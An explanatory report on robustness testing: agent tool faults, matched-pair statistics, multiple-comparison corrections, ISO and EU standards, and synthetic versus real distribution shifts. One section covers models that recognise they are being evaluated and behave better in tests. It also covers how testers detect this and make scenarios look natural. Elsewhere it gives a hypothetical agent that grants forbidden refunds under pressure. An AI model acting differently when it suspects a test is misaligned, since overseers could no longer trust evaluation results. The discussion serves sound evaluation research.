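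### False tool descriptions and unnoticed errors

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 67 edits to tools, using the model Hunyuan-3-High. Larger edits did not do more harm:

| Edit | Cases | Fall in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 |
| Removing an option from a tool's list of actions | 6 | 16.7 |
| Adding a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 |
| Removing a real tool | 19 | 5.3 |

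According to one new description, a tool for reading text files could open only certain file types. Xu and colleagues explain that a tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. A missing tool is easier to notice and work around.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. A fall of 21.1 points in 19 cases is a net loss of four tasks, compared with one in each of the other rows. The four groups also contain different tasks.

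Success rates also don't measure the extra computation that altered tasks can require. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded on an original one. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase. Some altered inputs led the agent to guess repeatedly, for example about the format of a tool's arguments.

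Xu and colleagues checked whether agents notice the edits by reading 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it clearly stated a problem but gave up without asking the user. It never suggested that someone had altered its input. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

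However, the edit may not have caused all 30 failures. An agent that solves a task in 80% of runs, with or without the edit, would succeed on the original and fail on the altered version in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2). Running each version several times would show which failures were due to chance.

The audit also covers only a small part of this model's loss on APEX-Agents. If the researchers scored all 300 altered runs, a 41-point fall equals the credit for about 123 complete tasks. Only ten of the audited failures come from APEX-Agents, so most of the loss must have come from other runs, including those that received partial credit. The agent may have behaved differently in those other runs.

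### When tools fail

Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* varied the wording of tasks and the reliability of tools together. It used 20 tasks, three of the levels of rewording described earlier, and two tool-failure rates (zero and 15–20% of calls). Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording and in 141 with the heaviest rewording tested.

Gupta also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are well out of date.

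Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose the changes in *AgentRobustBench* from documented failures, linking each of 22 types to a bug report for a widely used agent framework or to published research. In one report, an agent copied a user's typing mistake into the name of a tool, and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software froze. These reports are good evidence that such faults happen, but they don't show how often.

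Zhou and colleagues applied the changes to 199 short tasks and tested 21 models. Typing mistakes and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, error messages by about 30, and misleading information about tools by about 40. In the tests with misleading information, models often chose a tool whose name suggested low cost, even though its description listed a higher cost than the alternative.

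Rabanser and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Most models scored almost as well with tool faults as without them. Rewording the instructions still lowered many models' scores, though the newest models generally did somewhat better.

Differences in the models tested explain part of the disagreement. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, all the models that Zhou and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a current frontier model. Their test was also stricter, because the first tool call always failed and the agent got credit only for making a correct call on its next turn. One small model made no second call in 47% of its wrong responses, often because it told the user to try again later. That reply might be reasonable when the error is that the agent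 lacks permission, but it scores zero.

### Visible and silent faults

Xu and colleagues found large losses on models at least as recent as those that Rabanser and colleagues tested, so the age of the models can't fully explain the difference in results. Another possible explanation is that agents recover well from visible faults but miss silent ones. About 90% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a server failure message, whereas a false tool description produces no error message.

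Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this explanation in *When Tools Fail*, because they compared visible and silent faults on the same tasks. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task without faults and under four fault conditions. A visible fault returned an error message. A silent fault returned a response in the right format with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each type of fault affected either only the first call to a tool or every call to it.

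The fault always occurred at a chosen point in the task. If the agent could choose between several equivalent tools, the fault affected whichever it chose first, so it could not avoid the fault by luck. The agent could recover by trying again, using another tool, or stopping if the task had become impossible. The table gives the average recovery rate for nine models that had been warned that tools might fail.

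| | Visible fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81% | 28% |
| Every call | 38% | 18% |

On average, agents recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing failed, but only about 6% with silent faults. The warning raised the latter to 25–28%, so the model could find some of the errors when warned.

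A silent fault is a fair test only if the agent has some way to notice it. A negative stock count is clearly wrong, but the agent can't tell from a reported count of 14 that the true count is 12. In that case, the tester would need to provide a second source for the agent to check.

The same experiment suggests that visibility is only part of the explanation. When the first call failed with a visible error and there was no warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks, compared with 77% without faults. If agents handled visible errors almost perfectly, as the results of Rabanser and colleagues seem to suggest, this drop should have been small.

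The fault program that Rabanser and colleagues used may account for some of this. It selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the pseudocode they give, the program itself then retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance that a selected call still fails is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.021, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have an 81% chance of seeing no failures. If the experiments ran this way, the high scores mostly show that the program's retries worked.

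Silent changes can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues changed date formats and the names of data fields without telling the agents, and most models again scored almost as well as before. The information was still true, only in a different form. Agents seem to have the most trouble when a change makes information false or removes it without causing an error, as many of Xu and colleagues' edits did.

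It is less clear why rewording mattered. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos, and was told to keep all the information. The automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed formatting errors and very short outputs, but it would not have caught a rewrite that omitted a detail. Some of the drop may therefore come from missing information, which was also the most harmful change on Toolathlon.

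### Comparing conduct between versions of a scenario

An agent can pass its success check and still behave badly. The carmaker's agent might move the right appointment to the right day without confirming the customer's identity, and the database would end up the same as if it had confirmed it. To detect this, someone has to read the whole record of what the agent did.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check for rule violations in their customer-service tasks: unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of a rule. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation.

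A tester can use the same kind of review to find out what causes an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a customer asks the carmaker's agent for a refund that the rules forbid. The tester writes 200 such requests, with different customers and bookings, and makes a second version of each, adding only a threat by the customer to complain to the manager. The agent grants the refund in 6 of the original conversations (3%) and in 22 of those with a threat (11%).

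The extra sentence also makes the request longer, which might itself affect the agent. A third version could add a harmless sentence of the same length, perhaps about the weather. If the agent grants 7 refunds in that version, the threat is the likely cause of the difference.

Here the expected answer is a judgement about the agent's conduct, and an edit can change it. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o that an operation isn't unauthorised if the customer has explicitly confirmed it. Under that rule, if an edit removes the sentence in which a customer confirms a cancellation, the same cancellation becomes a violation. The tester has to decide whether an edit changes the expected answer before looking at the results, or the rates for the original and edited tasks will measure different things.

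The scenarios can also come from real conversations. The tester cuts a recording just before the decision of interest, changes one earlier detail, and lets the model write the next reply. OpenAI has used a similar method without the edit, in which a new model continues conversations that users had with an earlier one. Using real conversations keeps the requests realistic, but the earlier replies come from a different model, so the new one may face situations it would never have created itself. The same problem arises when a driving planner is tested on frames recorded from a human driver. If the model makes a tool call whose result isn't in the recording, the tester also needs a simulator to supply it.

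Other tools generate the entire scenario. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one language model plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores the conversation. Anthropic's Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears. These tools can search a wide range of situations quickly. However, if the model playing the user improvises, two conversations can differ in much more than the feature under study. Writing the user's messages in advance avoids this, but they may then not fit what the agent has just said.

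### When an edit reveals the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and an unnatural edit makes it more likely to notice. For example, if a customer threatens to complain and recites the exact rule she wants the agent to break, the model might conclude that somebody is testing whether it will give in. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if models act on such recognition, the results may no longer indicate how they behave in real use.

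This can distort a comparison between matched versions. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ the rate of the unwanted behaviour in those runs, and r₀ the rate in the others:

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose the agent grants forbidden refunds in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 12% of the others. If it recognises the original scenario as a test in 10% of runs, the observed rate of forbidden refunds is 11%. If an awkward edit raises recognition to 60%, that rate falls to 6%. The tester might conclude that the edited feature makes the agent more careful, although the feature had no effect within either group of runs.

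Testers can try to prevent this by making their edits look natural. Xu and colleagues tell their editing model to write in the original author's voice and to avoid obvious placeholder names and words such as "fake" and "benchmark". In their audit of 30 failures, the agent never suggested that someone had altered its input. This is mildly encouraging, but the audit covered only one model and did not measure whether that model recognised a test.

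To measure whether a model recognizes a test, the tester can search its reasoning and replies for signs of recognition. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* counts cases in which a model mentions, without being asked, that it is in a test. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) rates such signs from 1 to 7. They include hedged remarks, such as that a scenario feels simulated, and suspicions that the user is probing the model's limits. The word "test" isn't always a sign of recognition, because coding agents often mention software tests that have nothing to do with their own evaluation.

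A model may also remark during real work that a request looks like a test, so the count needs a baseline. For this, the institute collected records of its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the model mentions a test in 3% of real sessions and 4% of test sessions, the scenarios probably look much like real work to it, but a rate of 30% in test sessions would be a serious problem.

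According to the case study, a model may recognize a test because the task seems suspicious or because the environment is unrealistic, for example in how the simulated user writes or what the tools return. The study argues that suspicious tasks are less of a problem if they are equally common in real use, because the model would suspect a test there too. But testers often study rare situations, such as an opportunity to steal a password, so their tasks will be more suspicious than ordinary work. To find out which cause is responsible, a tester could combine real and invented tasks with real and simulated environments, as in the earlier experiment with food and grass.

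If the model recognizes a test more often in one version of a scenario than in the other, dropping the runs where it mentions a test may not fix the comparison. The remaining runs may come from the least suspicious scenarios, which could differ between the two versions. It is safer to rewrite the edit until the model mentions a test about equally often in both versions, then rerun both.

Even then, a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The tester could afterwards show the model a mix of real and test records and ask whether each one comes from a test. If the model can't tell them apart, the scenarios are probably realistic enough. If it can, it may still not have noticed during the task, because the question itself prompts it to look for clues.

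## Measuring how much the model's behaviour changes

After running the model on both the reference data and the adapted data, the tester compares the results. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Chance also affects the comparison, because the test covers a limited number of items and many models give different answers when run twice on the same input.

### Which measure answers which question

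Suppose the carmaker compares two classifiers. Classifier A scores 90% in clear air and 72% in fog, and classifier B scores 50% and 36%. A loses 18 points and B loses 14, so B has the smaller absolute drop. But A loses 20% of its original score (18/90) and B loses 28% (14/50), so A has the smaller relative degradation.

The absolute drop measures how many more signs in every hundred the classifier will misread, while relative degradation measures how much of its original ability it has lost. In the Toolathlon results of Xu and colleagues, for example, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 both lost about 9 points, but GLM-5.2 started from half the score, so its relative degradation was twice as large. Neither measure replaces the scores themselves, which show that classifier A reads twice as many signs in fog as B.

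| Question | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How many more mistakes per 100 records? | Absolute drop | Losses and gains that cancel out |
| How much of its ability does the model lose? | Relative degradation | A low starting score |
| How large a change can it handle? | Score at each severity | Differences between kinds of record |
| Where does it do worst? | Score of the worst group | Chance variation in small groups |
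| How often does its answer change? | Share of answers that flip | Whether the new answers are better or worse |
| What does a success cost? | Total cost divided by successes | A few very expensive runs |

Averaging over severities can hide a sudden failure. If one classifier scores 88, 86, 80, 70 and 46% at five increasing densities of fog, and another scores 78, 76, 74, 72 and 70%, both average 74%. The carmaker would probably want the second one for a route with dense fog.

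The worst group's score needs careful interpretation because the lowest of several scores partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten types of sign, and the carmaker tests it on 30 photographs of each type. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be just under 70%. Testing the lowest-scoring type again with new photographs would show whether the weakness is real.

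The tester should include failed runs when calculating the number of tokens used per success. If 100 runs on the original tasks use 10,000 tokens each and 80 succeed, the model uses 12,500 tokens per success. If 100 runs on the adapted tasks use 15,000 tokens each and 60 succeed, that figure doubles to 25,000, although the success rate falls by only a quarter.

### Comparing matched pairs

Suppose the carmaker tests a classifier on 300 photographs and their foggy copies. The classifier correctly classifies 240 signs in the originals and 210 in the foggy copies.

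| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in clear air | 195 | 45 | 240 |
| Wrong in clear air | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The drop is (45 − 15)/300, or 10 points. With b pairs lost, c gained and n in total, its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √57 / 300 ≈ 2.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 5 to 15 points.

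A tester who treated the two sets as unrelated would get a standard error of

√( 0.8 × 0.2/300 + 0.7 × 0.3/300 ) ≈ 3.5 points

and an interval from about 3 to 17. This is too wide because it allows for the possibility that one set happened to contain harder signs, although both sets show the same signs. With separate photographs for each condition, the carmaker would need about 584 in each set to match the precision of the 300 pairs.

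The precision also depends on how many outcomes change. If 30 signs had gone from correctly to incorrectly classified and none had gone the other way, the drop would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 60 pairs whose outcome changed. If fog made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would then occur less than once in 7,000 tests.

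The table records only whether each answer was right. If the classifier reads a "30" sign as "50" in clear air and as "80" in fog, the table marks both answers wrong, although the answer has changed. The table therefore shows only that at least 60 of the 300 answers changed.

### Many variants of the same item

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. That assumption fails when a tester makes several variants of each item. Xu and colleagues, for example, made 12 altered versions of each agent task.

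Suppose 25 tasks have 12 variants each, giving 300 episodes. If one task requires a spreadsheet function that the agent doesn't know, the agent may fail all 12 variants for the same reason. The within-task correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes are. It is 1 if all variants of a task always have the same outcome, and 0 if they are no more alike than variants of different tasks. With m variants per task, the number of independent episodes that would give the same precision is

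300 / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/6.5, or about 46. For an agent that succeeds in 60% of episodes, the margin of error is then about ±14 points, compared with ±5.5 points for 300 independent episodes.

Adding more variants of each task barely increases the effective sample size. Even with 100 variants of each task, the 2,500 episodes would be equivalent to fewer than 50 independent ones. Spreading 300 episodes over 50 tasks, with six variants each, would raise the effective sample size from 46 to about 86 if the correlation stayed the same.

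To measure the drop, the tester can subtract the average result of each task's 12 variants from the task's reference score, then calculate the interval from the 25 differences. This also accounts for the dependence that arises if the agent ran each original task only once. All 12 comparisons for a task then share the same reference run, so one lucky success can make 12 ordinary failures look like losses. Repeating the reference run would make the differences more precise.

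### Running the unchanged test again

When a model's outputs vary, keeping only the items it got right on the reference data makes its accuracy appear to drop even if the edit has no effect. Some testers select items this way, reasoning that the model can't do worse on items it already got wrong.

In the earlier example, an agent completes each task in 80% of runs. Out of 100 tasks, the tester would keep the 80 or so that the agent completed. If the agent tried those tasks again without any edits, it would complete about 64 of them, and its success rate would fall from 100% to 80%.

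The loss is smaller if most tasks are either very easy or very hard for the agent. If it always completes 60 of the tasks and completes the other 40 half the time, it will again complete about 80 on the first attempt, but about 70 of those on the second. The apparent loss disappears only if, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. The selection also removes every task on which the edited version could have shown a gain.

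It is better to keep all the items and run the unchanged versions at least twice, to measure how many outcomes change by chance. The tester should also include a **harmless edit** that is similar to the intended one in length, position and method, like the sentence about the weather in the refund example. For a misleading tool description, the harmless edit could be a similar rewording that keeps the description true.

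The next table gives invented results for an agent on 300 tasks. The agent completed 240 of them in the first run on the original versions.

| Version | Completed | Lost since first run | Gained since first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 240 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless rewording | 234 | 20 | 14 |
| Misleading description | 210 | 45 | 15 |

The misleading description changed 20% of the outcomes, but 8% changed without any edit. The misleading description lowered the score by 10 points and the harmless rewording lowered it by 2, so the misleading content seems to account for about 8 points of the drop. The 2-point drop could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6. To get an interval for the effect of the misleading content, the tester should pair each misleading version with its harmless version.

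Adding new items usually makes an estimate of the average drop more precise than rerunning the old ones does. Repeated runs matter more for identifying which items the edit affected, and a few runs are often not enough. If the agent completes a task in all five original runs and in two of five edited runs, a split at least that uneven would occur about 17% of the time even if the edit had no effect.

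### Testing many changes on a limited budget

Fog, blur and poor light often occur together, and a classifier that handles each one alone may fail when they combine. If each change has five severities and can also be left out, three kinds of change give 6³ = 216 settings, and four kinds give 1,296.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by testing only single changes and pairs, then predicting the results for larger combinations. With three kinds of change, it tests the unaltered data, 15 single changes and 75 pairs, and predicts the results for 125 triple combinations.

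The simplest way to predict a model's score under several changes at once is to assume that the changes act independently and multiply the scores for each one. In the paper's example, a model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes, so its predicted score under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. This works only if the model makes no mistakes on unaltered data. If a classifier scores 90% on unaltered data and two changes have no effect, it also scores 90% under each change, but the product wrongly predicts 81% for the pair. Dividing the product by the score on unaltered data once for every change after the first gives the correct 90%.

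Changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on their test results. It takes the severity of each change and predicts how likely the tested model is to be right. On four image tasks and one language task, they report an aggregate error of less than 7% and 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. The reduction was 58% on the language task and 83% on German traffic signs. Much of the extra reduction came from ending a test early when successive batches of 100 records gave nearly the same score.

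The errors were larger when all three changes had a severity of at least 3, where the carmaker would most need the predictions. The forest had not been trained on any of these 27 settings, and its error in the average score reached 0.109, or about 11 points, on one task. Errors were also higher and more variable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other three tasks.

Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when a failure appears only under three or more changes at once. Adding some triple combinations to the training data improved the predictions. The carmaker could therefore test a random sample of triples, compare the results with the predictions, and add more triples to the training data if the two differ.

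Combined changes can also make a picture unrecognisable. To find such pictures, Arif and colleagues used a score that compares altered pictures with unaltered ones in a network's learned representation. But two settings with the same score could produce one picture that people can identify and one that they can't, so a person still has to check a sample.

*TESTNAV* (2026) describes a method that searches for harmful combinations instead of predicting every score. It looks for settings that damage performance as much as possible while keeping the input close to the original. These two aims conflict, so the result is a *Pareto front*, a set of settings for which no alternative does more damage without altering the input more. As with the earlier search for harmful shifts, the tester should measure the chosen settings again on new records.

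### False alarms and the pass threshold

If a tester tries 20 changes that have no effect, and the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Several methods can correct for this.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change has no effect. Suppose six changes give p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.3. Without a correction, the first five fall below 0.05.

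- The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0083. Only the first change passes this limit.
- *Holm's* method starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by 6, then by 5, then by 4, stopping at the first value above its limit. It flags two changes, because 0.009 is below 0.01 but 0.02 is above 0.0125.
- The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged changes. It compares the k-th smallest value with 0.05 × k/6 and flags everything up to the largest k that meets its limit. Here it flags four changes.

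Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but they miss more real problems than Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is often the better choice in a first search for weaknesses, because the tester can recheck each flagged change and an overlooked failure may be harmful.

To decide whether a model passes, the tester should choose the largest acceptable drop before the test, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. Failing to detect a drop doesn't show that it is small, since a test with only ten photographs would miss almost any drop.

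The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), on statistical tests of neural network robustness, also requires testers to set a threshold in advance. The system counts as robust if the measured drop is below it. With a threshold of 12 points, the carmaker's classifier would pass, because its measured drop was 10. But the interval extends to 15, so the true drop could easily be above the threshold. If the carmaker required the whole interval to lie below 12 points, it would need about 1,800 pairs at the same rates of loss and gain. It should also choose between these two rules before the test.

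Whether a model passes can also depend on the choice of measure. The draft allows tests based on the drop in performance or on the share of cases that fail, for example because the answer changes. With a limit of 15%, the classifier would pass the first test because its performance drops by 10 points, but fail the second because at least 20% of its answers change.

If the classifier has to pass under every change, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to prevent a false pass. A classifier that is unsafe in dense fog can pass overall only if it wrongly passes the fog test, however many other tests there are. But with more tests, a good classifier is more likely to fail one by chance.

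### What standards require and what to report

ISO's series on neural-network robustness has three parts. Part 1, ISO (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a network has a property and may produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3 is the closest to the tests described here. Its December 2025 draft was open for comment, and ISO has since registered a final draft for formal approval, so the wording may have changed.

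Under the December draft, testers must describe the conditions in which people will use the system, justify their thresholds, and document how they selected, generated or altered the data, including the tools they used. They must test each change separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations. Each part of the intended conditions has its own threshold, so a good average can't make up for failing one. The draft recommends that paired records differ only in the feature under test.

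However, ISO's draft doesn't require a minimum number of test items, confidence intervals for the drop, repeated runs, a harmless edit or a correction for multiple comparisons. A test could meet the draft's requirements and still be too small to support its conclusion.

European standards matter because the EU's AI Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it conforms to the relevant *harmonised standards*, which the EU lists in its Official Journal. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the quality management standard has appeared so far. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

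The European robustness standard is at an early stage, so testers have no finished standard to follow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate topics on which it has requested standards. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to a planned standard on both topics, numbered prEN 18229-2. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, shows that by July 2026 that number belonged to a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, shows that work on a separate robustness part, 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026.

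A general standard may also leave robustness too loosely defined. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and where it operates. It criticises the planned standards for lacking this detail and proposes adding more specific layers for particular uses.

Whatever standard applies, someone else can judge a test on adapted data only if the report contains:

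- the reference dataset and its source, the exact version of the model, and its settings and tools;
- the shift, the program or instructions that produced it, the severity scale, and the rule for the expected answer;
- the number of records made, rejected and tested for each change and severity, with the results of human checks;
- both scores, along with the number of items lost and gained;
- the number of separate items, the variants of each, the runs of each variant, and the method used to calculate the intervals;
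- the results of repeating the unchanged test and of the harmless edit;
- every change tested, including those that had no effect, and any correction for multiple comparisons;
- the pass threshold, when the tester set it, and any later departure from the plan;
- the matched records and the model's output for each, or the reason for withholding them.

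## How well these tests predict behaviour under real shifts

Even a well-controlled, fully reported test on adapted data can be a poor predictor of how models perform under a real shift, such as fog. To check this, researchers need many models and some labelled data from a real shift. They score every model on the reference, adapted and real data, then test whether the adapted scores predict the real ones better than the reference scores alone do. If not, the adapted data don't improve the prediction.

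### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose the carmaker has some labelled photographs taken in real fog and tests four classifiers on them. It knows from earlier tests that ordinary classifiers lose 15 points in artificial fog and 20 points in real fog. The last two columns show how far each classifier is above or below those expectations.

| Classifier | Clear air (%) | Artificial fog (%) | Real fog (%) | Artificial fog, against expectation | Real fog, against expectation |
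|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 47 | 38 | +2 | −2 |
| B | 70 | 53 | 48 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 80 | 67 | 62 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 90 | 73 | 72 | −2 | +2 |

Scores in artificial and real fog have a correlation of 0.99, but this is not strong evidence for the artificial fog. Clear-air scores predict real-fog scores just as well, because the better classifiers are better in every condition. The last two columns are uncorrelated. Of the two classifiers that did better than expected in artificial fog, one also did better than expected in real fog and the other did worse.

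Researchers usually draw this as a scatter plot. Each model is a point, with its reference score on the horizontal axis and its score under the shift on the vertical axis. A model that loses nothing lies on the diagonal, and ordinary models often lie close to a line somewhere below it. A model above that line handles the shift better than its reference score would suggest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call its height above the line **effective robustness**:

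ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the reference data, and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The function β gives the expected accuracy under the shift of an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy as f.

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher under the shift, but this could be mostly because it started higher. Suppose the shift divides an ordinary model's odds of a right answer by three. An ordinary model that starts at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 3, or 57%. One that starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The first model therefore scores 18 points higher than expected for its starting accuracy, and the second scores 1 point higher.

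Taori and colleagues fit their line on a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where dividing the odds by a constant moves every model down by the same amount. They fit it only to models without special robustness training.

High effective robustness isn't always useful, because a training method could lower both of a model's scores and still lift it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much the method changes the model's accuracy under the shift. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

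### ImageNet models in 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 trained or designed to be robust, and 30 trained on far more data. The artificial shifts included adversarial changes and 38 image corruptions. The seven natural shifts used only unaltered pictures. One was the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, another showed familiar objects in varied scenes, and others came from videos.

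Robustness to artificial shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. It was at most a weak predictor, and the reference score was a much better one. For ordinary models, a line fitted to the reference score explained almost all the variation in accuracy on the ImageNet replication (r² = 1.00), 95% on the varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames.

Training on more diverse data was the only measure that helped under several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three models trained this way were between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

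Results on two of the natural shifts go partly against the general finding. For these shifts, the researchers took groups of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models lay 6.7 points above the line on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense, since an adversarial test also measures the worst result among many tiny changes. Robustness to an artificial change may therefore carry over when the real change works in a similar way. However, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these frames than the ordinary version.

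The way people select the real data also matters. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker models scored close to chance on it, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so a single line couldn't fit both groups.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the effect sizes may differ today. Distinguishing robustness from general ability is the same problem for newer models.

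### Artificial and real weather in street scenes

A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), was much more favourable to artificial shifts. It examined semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. The study lists 26 combinations of model design and feature-extracting network for this dataset, from the 2015 UNet to the 2023 InternImage.

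The researchers tested models on Cityscapes validation photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the third of five severities. They tested the same models on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the true labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over classes.

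The table gives the correlations across models. The intervals are approximate. They treat the 26 combinations as independent, but many share a design, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
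| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Artificial snow ranked the models well, even though it looks quite different from real snow. Artificial fog did badly. Artificial frost appeared to predict performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, although the two intervals overlap a lot. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that future work try corruptions that account for distance, which might improve the artificial fog.

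Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers no longer need to photograph real shifts. That goes too far for a carmaker concerned mainly with fog or darkness. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the performance loss. If three models score 70, 60 and 50 in artificial snow and 40, 30 and 20 in real snow, the correlation is perfect, but the artificial test overestimates each model's real-snow score by 30 points. Agnihotri and colleagues limit one statement of their conclusion to relative comparisons.

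### Whether the two studies conflict

These are raw correlations, so they don't answer the question that Taori and colleagues asked. The missing step is to remove the effect of the reference score. If A is the score on adapted data, N the score under the natural shift and R the reference score, the partial correlation does this:

( r_AN − r_AR × r_NR ) / √( (1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_NR²) )

Each r is the ordinary correlation between two of the scores. With r_AN at 0.76, the partial correlation depends on the other two. If the reference score had a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other scores, the partial correlation would be about 0.62, and the artificial corruptions would add a lot of information beyond the reference score. If both correlations were 0.87, the partial correlation would be close to zero.

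Some evidence suggests that the reference score plays a part. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detection models. In both groups, models that scored better on unaltered pictures tended to do better under their worst corruption. There were exceptions, such as the segmentation design DeepLabV3, which did not perform well on corrupted pictures. The corrupted scores therefore contain some information that the reference scores don't, but whether that information also predicts performance in real weather is still an open question.

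The studies also differ in the real shifts they used. Agnihotri and colleagues compared artificial weather with real weather, while many of the natural shifts in the 2020 study came from collecting pictures in a new way. There is little reason to expect blur or artificial snow to predict how a model handles an unfamiliar choice of scenes. Both findings can be right, since tests with artificial weather may be useful for ranking segmentation models in some real weather even if robustness to artificial corruptions is a poor guide to natural shifts in general.

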